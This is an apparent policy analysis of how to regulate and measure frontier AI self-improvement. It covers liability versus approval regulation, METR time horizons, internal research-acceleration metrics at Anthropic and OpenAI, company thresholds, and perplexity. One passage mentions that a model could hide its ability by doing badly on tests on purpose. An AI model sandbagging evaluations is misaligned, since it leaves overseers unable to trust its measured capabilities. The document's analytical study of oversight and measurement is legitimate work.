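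A national law doesn't bind foreign rivals, and it may drive research abroad. Drug regulation offers some reassurance. Europe long had looser rules than the United States, but *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that Europe moved towards the American standard rather than the reverse. The reassurance is limited because a drug company needs regulators' approval to make money from a drug, whereas an AI company can benefit from a research model without selling it.

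### Shavell's conditions

Economists often approach the choice between lawsuits and safety rules through Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). Shavell identified four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

For frontier AI, regulation has an advantage over liability because developers might be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or might escape a lawsuit. Victims would struggle to show which model wrote a piece of malicious code, and even more to trace a flaw to an earlier model that helped build the one that harmed them. A bad enough catastrophe might leave no working court to sue in. Liability normally costs less to run, because courts act only after harm while a regulator has to check everyone,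 but with roughly five frontier companies to check, the saving is small. Knowledge clearly favours liability, since developers know their models far better than any official does.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put these ideas into equations. A company spends x on precautions, and p(x), the chance of an accident, falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, society wants the company to minimise

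x + p(x) × h.

The company itself minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where y is everything it owns and q is the chance that victims sue. Once h exceeds y, a worse accident costs the company nothing extra.

In an invented example, a company that spends x billion dollars on precautions has a 0.1/(1 + x) chance of an accident, or 10% if it spends nothing. An accident would do $4 trillion of harm, the company owns $500 billion, and there is an even chance that victims sue. Society would want the company to spend $19 billion, which cuts the risk to 0.5%, but the company will choose to spend $4 billion, which leaves the risk at 2%. If the accident were a hundred times worse, the right level of spending would rise to $199 billion, but the company would still spend $4 billion because it can't lose more than it owns.

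The regulator in Shavell's model can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard demands too much of the safest companies and too little of the most dangerous. Shavell proves that regulation still does better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if the companies are similar enough for one standard to suit them. Using both is often best, because liability pushes the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires, so the standard can be lower than it would be on its own. But if q or y is very low, liability adds nothing.

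In this model, a company cannot withdraw a product. Each accident happens once, and a court sets the damages. Irreversibility still matters, because harm that nobody can stop keeps growing until it exceeds what the company owns. Beyond that point, only a standard can make the company take more precautions as the danger grows.

For catastrophes, Shavell's conditions point fairly clearly to regulation. But they don't show that the regulation should be a capability test, because Shavell assumes a regulator who knows which precautions reduce accidents and by how much, and nobody knows that about frontier models.

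### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Shavell left out the possibility of learning. A regulator who is unsure about a product today may know much more after a year of use, which is a reason to release it and watch. Henry and colleagues modeled this choice.

In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before launch, the firm can pay for tests. After launch, ordinary use provides evidence for free, but if the product is bad, the public suffers in the meantime. Everyone sees the same evidence and keeps a running estimate of the chance that the product is good. A planner who cared only about society would abandon the product if the estimate fell to a low level, s, and launch it if the estimate reached a high level, S. After launch, the planner would withdraw the product if the estimate dropped to z, a level between s and S. An unregulated firm makes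 money whether the product is good or bad, so it launches at once and never withdraws.

In this model, liability charges the firm for as long as a bad product stays on the market, which gives the firm a reason to test and to withdraw. But a firm that pays for all the harm of a bad product and receives only part of the benefit of a good one will give up on too many projects, so the best charge is less than the full damage. A power to order withdrawal is easier on the firm because the firm keeps its earnings until the order comes. If both tools lead to withdrawal at the same point, the firm keeps testing for longer before giving up under the withdrawal power. Under approval regulation, the regulator controls both launch and withdrawal, and the firm decides only when to stop testing and give up.

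Liability does better than approval if a good product brings little benefit to people other than the firm. If it benefits them a great deal, approval does better, and the regulator should drop liability altogether and set a launch standard somewhat below the planner's, so that firms keep trying. Opponents of strict testing can fairly cite this result, because AI research may well produce large benefits that developers can't charge for, such as knowledge that leads to new medicines. In that case, the model implies that a lenient form of approval is best.

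However, these results assume that withdrawal works and costs nothing. In an appendix to their November 2018 draft, Henry and colleagues add a cost of withdrawal. As this cost rises, the planner withdraws less readily, demands stronger evidence before launch, and abandons more projects, including some good ones. Once withdrawal costs at least as much as leaving a bad product in place forever, the planner never withdraws, so the launch decision is final.

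Releasing a model requires more confidence that it is good if it can't be recalled. Suppose a good model is worth $10 billion to society, while a bad one does $9 billion of damage if the developer can recall it in time and $90 billion if nobody can. Release is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is good exceeds about 47% with a recall available, or 90% without one.

| Tool | If recall is cheap | If recall is impossible |
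|---|---|---|
| Liability | Gives the firm a reason to test and to withdraw a bad product | Can only deter a launch, and only up to what the firm could pay |
| Withdrawal order | Limits the damage | Does nothing |
| Approval before launch | Can accept weaker evidence, since withdrawal corrects some mistakes | Needs stronger evidence, because this is the last chance to stop the product |

Some catastrophes would also happen all at once, without earlier warning signs. Henry and colleagues consider this case in an appendix to the 2021 revision. A withdrawal order would come only after the harm, so the regulator has to rely on approval and liability. Liability works in their analysis because the firm can pay the charge. But Shavell's point about limited assets implies that a firm may be unable to pay for the largest harms, so the regulator has to rely mainly on approval to prevent them.

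All this assumes that the tests before release are informative. If a model's score doesn't indicate whether it is dangerous, a stricter standard only delays its release. Some facts about a model may also emerge only in use. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse the case in which regulators learn how harmful an activity is only after it starts, and undoing it is costly. AI developers can partly address this problem by releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Use by a few customers can produce real evidence while the developer is still able to switch the model off. This isn't possible if the developer publishes the weights on the first day.

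### What would an FDA for AI involve?

New drugs routinely need approval before sale, and in 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create something similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI. Many people have since made the comparison loosely, but Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, set out what FDA-style approval for AI would involve.

Approval regulation requires a firm to run tests before it takes the next step, and lets the regulator veto that step based on the results. A drug company, for example, first tests a new molecule on animals, then checks for toxicity in healthy volunteers, and then runs larger trials of safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA follows these trials as they happen, reads a huge file of results and decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, it can demand further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the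 drug's label or remove the drug from sale, so it acts both before and after harm.

A regulator needs both experiments and a veto, because it would be guessing without the experiments and could do little about a bad result without the veto. Having both also changes how companies behave. The FDA usually wants more proof than a drug company would, so the company runs more trials and runs them the way the FDA prefers. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they will soon need the FDA's approval again and have a reason to behave well now. AI developers would probably have the same reason, since they replace their best models so often. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which requires tests but sets no pass mark, would give officials the data without most of these incentives.

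FDA-style approval suits AI badly in several ways, and self-improvement makes most of them worse. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can alter an AI model after approval by training it further or giving it new tools, and someone has to decide when the result counts as a new product. If a system improved itself every day, the regulator would have to either approve a new version daily or let one approval cover untested versions.

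Unlike a drug that fails its trials and stays on the shelf, an AI model can cause harm before release, because thieves can steal it and its developer may already be using it for research. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should be required before a large training run, not just before sale.

Another problem is that AI testers know less than drug regulators about what to look for. Doctors have measured liver damage for decades, and drug trials include enough patients to show how often a drug causes it. AI catastrophes have no such record, so testers look for the dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

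Regulators also have to know that the tests took place. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face far less scrutiny. Even in medicine, companies neglect some required studies. One review of drugs the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. This suggests that testing rules need enforcement, but it also supports testing before release, because companies have a much stronger reason to finish a trial when approval depends on it.

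Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, mainly because rigorous testing would be hard to enforce and there are no established warning signs of catastrophe. They don't think these obstacles are permanent. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation for frontier AI, also recommends that governments work on several preparatory steps before applying it.

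### The case for liability

Someone can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still prefer liability to compulsory testing. A developer sees its model's training, logs and near misses. Compulsory tests give it a reason to pass those tests, whereas liability gives it a reason to look for any danger, including dangers no official has thought of, and to use whichever safeguard works best. In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, a study of the law that limits what US nuclear operators must pay after an accident, Heyes (2002) argues that private investors generally choose well "if exposed to the full consequences of their actions".

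A company can't lose more than it owns, so no company could pay in full for the largest harms. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could tell which developers are reckless, because they would want to inspect developers and charge the reckless ones more. If insurers can't tell, careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and both have less reason to take care. Insurers would therefore need to measure how dangerous each model is, and would probably end up requiring capability tests of their own. Even then, a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurers too.

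Courts could instead make developers pay extra for small accidents that could easily have been disasters, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still have the money. This is probably the best answer to the problem of limited assets, but it works only if small accidents happen before a catastrophe does.

Acting after harm will probably be enough if Salvaggio and other sceptics of runaway self-improvement are right, because problems will appear while they are small, developers will fix them, and courts will learn from real cases. That is a good reason not to build a strict approval system around self-improvement alone. It is a weaker reason to oppose testing, because if the sceptics are right, few models will reach a well-chosen threshold and the rule will rarely delay a release. The sceptics' evidence may also soon be out of date, given how fast Claude has improved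 on Anthropic's test of speeding up code, although that test measures engineering and Salvaggio's doubts are about research judgement.

A period without accidents wouldn't prove the sceptics right either. In the single-blow model from Henry and colleagues, everyone grows more confident with each accident-free day, whether the product is good or bad.

Another objection, familiar from the defence of SB 53, is that a rule written early will lock in the wrong test. Developers would keep training their models to do well on it long after researchers had found a better one. Drug trials improved along with pharmacology and statistics, and US law changed in stages. Carpenter and Ezell recount that a 1906 act let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but the law didn't require review before sale until the 1930s, or proof that a drug works until 1962. On this view, governments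 should start with reporting rules and wait for the science to mature. Carpenter and Ezell are sympathetic to learning this way, but they acknowledge that the worst AI risks may create conditions that are hard to escape.

A legislature can avoid part of this problem by requiring a test in law and letting an agency choose and revise it, but that gives officials a lot of discretion. Henry and colleagues concede that regulators struggle to build expertise in fast-moving industries and can end up serving the interests of the industries they regulate. Lawsuits are less vulnerable to industry influence because victims bring them.

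These strengths are good reasons to keep liability alongside a test. Legislators would then have to decide whether people can still sue a company whose model has passed. The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on similar questions, shielding makers of approved medical devices from such claims in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) but declining to shield a drug maker in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Henry and colleagues justify a shield only when a good product benefits others so much that fear of lawsuits would stop firms from developing it. Frontier AI might meet that condition. But their analysis assumes that the regulator sees all the firm's test results, whereas an AI developer may know of a danger that the official test missed. If passing the test protected the developer from lawsuits, the developer would have much less reason to act on what it knew.

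## How is the ability to speed up AI research measured?

Every frontier model speeds up AI research to some extent, so a test that checked only for this would flag all of them. A regulator worried about an intelligence explosion needs to know whether each gain in capability speeds up later gains enough for progress to keep accelerating, even if the company hires no one and buys no more chips. That is harder to measure than whether a model speeds up research at all.

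### The growth condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-sustaining acceleration" and works out when it happens. Lead author Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given level. If a new method halves the computing needed, efficiency doubles. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time it takes to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700. In the simplest version that includes help from AI, acceleration sustains itself if

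a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%, without help from AI. Past discoveries can make later ones easier, but researchers usually find the easy ones first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1. The other two terms describe AI's help. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the models' capabilities by c%, and each 1% gain in capabilities raises the pace of improvement by b%.

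The cutoff is 1 because the growth rate is the pace of improvement divided by the current level of efficiency. At a total of 1, the pace doubles whenever efficiency doubles, so the growth rate stays the same. Suppose a is 0.4. If b × c is 0.3, the total is 0.7, and the growth rate falls by about 19% each time efficiency doubles. If b × c is 0.8, the total is 1.2, and the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling. Machines design better machines in both cases, as Good imagined, but progress keeps accelerating only in the second.

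These percentages can change as AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two jobs that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that job's computing to zero, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues think such uneven help is likely to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because of something AI can't speed up. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI without improving as quickly at most other work.

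To estimate how close AI is to meeting the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%. A ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% a point, and about four times as productive at 15%. They think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon. The estimate is shaky because it relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity. They also found no public data on what share of research spending goes on running AI models.

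*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one model to the next. A company's number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast while the number is below 1. For example, if AI doubled the pace of research only once, the company would move twice as fast but would not keep accelerating.

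So a measurement of speed can't settle the matter alone. In a note on the growth model, METR (2026) considers the most uncertain part to be the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is b in the formula. Most existing instruments don't measure this effect.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which measures capability. It is the length of task, judged by how long skilled humans take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To compute it, METR gives tasks to people with the right expertise and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and records which attempts succeed. Long tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

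Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people one hour and 20% of those that take 16 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, a sixteenfold drop over four doublings of task length. The fitted logistic curve divides the odds by the same amount at each doubling, in this case by two.

| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
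| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person four hours, so no one can rely on it for tasks of that length. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work, since it might finish such a task in ten minutes. Someone who needs an 80% success rate should give it only tasks that take a person an hour or less. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, explains what such a number means, using the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

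*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. Time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

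The full title of that report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and one reason is that models become too capable for the existing tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Suppose the next model in the example completes 80% of the 16-hour tasks, and nobody has timed anything longer. If its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, its horizon is 64 hours. If they fall by a factor of four, its horizon is 32 hours. Testers can't tell from the data which is right, because the model's success rate only falls to 50% on tasks longer than any they have timed. Anthropic reports that METR had this problem with Claude Mythos Preview and could only put its horizon at "at least" 16 hours. Longer tasks would fix this for a while, but timing two specialists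 on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, and at the current rate of progress those tasks would also be too short within months.

The other reason is that much research has no answer a computer can check. In one task from METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness looks like a lag rather than a fixed limit.

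Even on coding tasks, an automatic check can overstate a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs, and a model passes if its fix makes the project's own tests succeed. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the passing fixes by recent agents.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a sharper version of this criticism. It uses benchmark scores to estimate models' 80% horizon, the length of task they should complete 80% of the time, and compares the estimates with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour benchmark horizon can be given 27 hours of somebody's job. But the choice of 80%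 probably exaggerates the gap. Agents at these companies do some kinds of work well and others badly, whatever the length of the task, and a few kinds of short task that they often fail can reduce an 80% horizon to almost nothing.

Time horizons are also weak evidence about b in the growth condition. A tenfold longer horizon might make a developer's research ten times faster or hardly faster at all, depending on what else limits the research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct approach. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

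If METR repeated this pilot with each new model, it would learn how much each gain in capability speeds up at least one kind of research, which is close to what the growth condition needs. Random assignment also rules out the explanation that better researchers simply prefer better models. But the pilot was small, and its task could be scored by timing, which is the sort of work where AI helps most.

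### What companies count

AI companies have far more data than any outside tester because they can watch thousands of agents do real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were contributing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday by research staff. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

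These numbers measure activity, and a researcher who runs twice as many experiments may learn only slightly more. OpenAI also points out that its supply of computing grew over the same period. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), comes closer to measuring what agents can do alone. In October, agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about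 four times the August figure. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the daily bills of the heaviest users at up to $23,000.

The doubling from 23% to 46% is impressive but hard to interpret, partly because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They probably hold back work they expect an agent to fail at, so the success rate overstates the share of all research that agents could do. They also delegate harder work as agents improve, so the rise understates the progress. In the September study, another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. A regulator could reduce these problems by drawing a random sample of research tasks and having outsiders grade the results, but they would need to see a lot of confidential work.

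Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes has a similar weakness, as does its finding that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. If writing code once took half of an engineer's time and is now eight times faster, the whole job is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the job would be only twice as fast.

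Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same number. Suppose research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each took half of engineers' time. Even if writing code took no time, engineers would produce at most twice as much of it, because the other work would fill their time. The actual rise was eightfold, so the proportions can't be fixed, and engineers must find the extra code worth having. Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree. One weakness in the argument is that the extra code may be much less valuable than the old code, since a team can test many more ideas without finding good ones more often.

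Surveys seem to avoid this problem, since staff can take the value of the code into account. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that a real fourfold gain would help Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely.

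Judgement about what to try next is the hardest ability to measure. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, but it still depends on Claude judging other Claude models' answers fairly.

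### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In May 2026, METR published a review of an argument that Anthropic had built on evidence of this sort. Anthropic had concluded in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

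A more basic problem was that the argument dealt with full automation and overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research well before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that outsiders couldn't see.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and the model had been in public use for some time without any reports that it had automated a key field. Anthropic was probably right, but a regulator with only the company's report could not have known that.

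Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks investigating at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

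This is about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, but the figure depends on METR's method of calculation, and other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

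METR also guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though this is the least certain of its numbers. If the causes add up, Anthropic is moving at about twice its earlier pace with AI's help and would be moving at about 1.2 times that earlier pace without it. AI's share matters more for self-improvement than the total acceleration does, because a company that speeds up by buying chips must keep buying them, while one that speeds up through AI may get further gains from its next model.

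Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its first paragraph that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, laments in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on whether the acceleration can continue. He also notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes the result somewhat more credible.

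One doubling isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic meets the growth condition. A self-sustaining acceleration would produce a series of rising measurements, such as 1.9 this year and 3 the next, with AI causing most of the increase and staff and computing growing no faster than before.

A general index such as AECI could also miss a model that is particularly good at research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. This looks like the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, although one model is weak evidence.

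An ordinary pre-release test is much cruder than an eleven-week assessment inside the company. METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using remote access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It found the model substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on checkable tasks. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR refers readers to the longer assessment for a broader view of automation at Anthropic.

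### From measurements to thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on how much help with AI research should count as dangerous. OpenAI's thresholds are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's are in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Level | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable, mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
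| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | AI progress roughly doubles in pace |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

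Most of these levels describe a result inside the company, which testing the model alone cannot measure. A tester could try the model on a researcher's tasks, but the results would not show whether the company's progress had doubled. Google DeepMind's level uses the word "substantially", so the company decides how much is enough.

Anthropic's threshold is numerical, but in 2026 it was still hard to tell whether the company had crossed it. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated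 a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have passed "dramatic acceleration".

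The public statement was defensible but misleading, because the measurement isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. With METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, applying a rule that takes effect once a company has probably doubled its pace is close to a coin toss. A legislature could avoid this by stating who bears the uncertainty. Anthropic is well over the threshold if the duty begins when the top of the interval passes 2, but has some way to go if it begins only when the bottom does. Using the top of the interval would cause more false alarms, but it would also give companies a reason to measure carefully, since a narrower interval could spare them the duty.

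One objection critics make to OpenAI's Critical level is that it comes too late. A model can reach it by speeding up AI progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several months" means six, two and a half years' worth of progress will have happened before the model meets the condition. A model can also reach Critical by being a superhuman research scientist, but that gives little warning either, because by then the model is better than the people who would have to check its work.

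Another objection is that nobody can measure a fivefold acceleration. The framework doesn't define a new generation of models or give a way to tell whether two generations represent equal progress. Even for basic training methods, where the data are best, Epoch AI's 95% interval for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency is 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because the ordinary pace is uncertain by a factor of about three, a fivefold acceleration will be difficult to prove until it has lasted a long time.

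OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has reached the level. Its system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, lists outside evaluators for biology and hacking but none for self-improvement. The framework lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

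OpenAI can fairly answer that Critical is its top level and that the High level is supposed to bring in safeguards much earlier. A threshold based on actual results also has an advantage over a test score, because a model that has already sped up the company's work can't hide its ability by doing badly on purpose. As for self-certification, OpenAI wrote in September that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and its policy blueprint proposes that outside assessors measure it. These changes would improve the measurement, but the threshold would not be reached any earlier.

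One proposed replacement is a halt when an independent body judges that a model's METR time horizon has reached two months of human work. An advantage is that the time horizon is a single published number that OpenAI doesn't control. If it doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach two working months, or about 340 hours, around the end of 2027. But METR would need tasks about that long to measure it, and each attempt by a human would take two months. The result would still show how well models do tasks with checkable answers, not how much they speed up their developers. To measure that speedup, an independent body would need internal records like those METR saw at Anthropic, which METR had only because Anthropic agreed to share them.

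## Could one standard intelligence score decide which systems are covered?

A mandatory test needs a rule that determines which systems have to take it. Current laws mostly use training compute and company revenue. Both are easy to measure but only loosely related to what a model can do, so a standard score for general ability would be useful if one existed.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested a standard intelligence score in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. To measure progress, they favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ" (quoted in Constantin, 2026,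 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't give a number or name anyone to enforce it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is harsh, but it will be hard to rebut until somebody proposes a number.

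### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If those were p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × ... × pN)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

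Companies usually report loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.04 in this example. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

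Text prediction may be a reasonable measure of intelligence, because predicting the last line of a proof is much easier for a system that can follow the proof. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict.

Perplexity can also keep falling long after a model has mastered every exam, whereas benchmark scores often level off. On MMLU, a popular exam for models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but scores then stalled. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. A company can also measure perplexity before the later stages of training, while there is still time to change plans.

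It is hard to translate a loss into an ability. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) links loss to how long a model can pass for human. Suppose a judge reads a text one word at a time to decide whether a machine wrote it. If the model's loss is 0.01 above the lowest possible loss on human text, the judge needs roughly 230 words to reach odds of 10 to 1, or about 2,300 words if the excess is 0.001. Liu combined this idea with the usual relation between computing and loss, and estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP.

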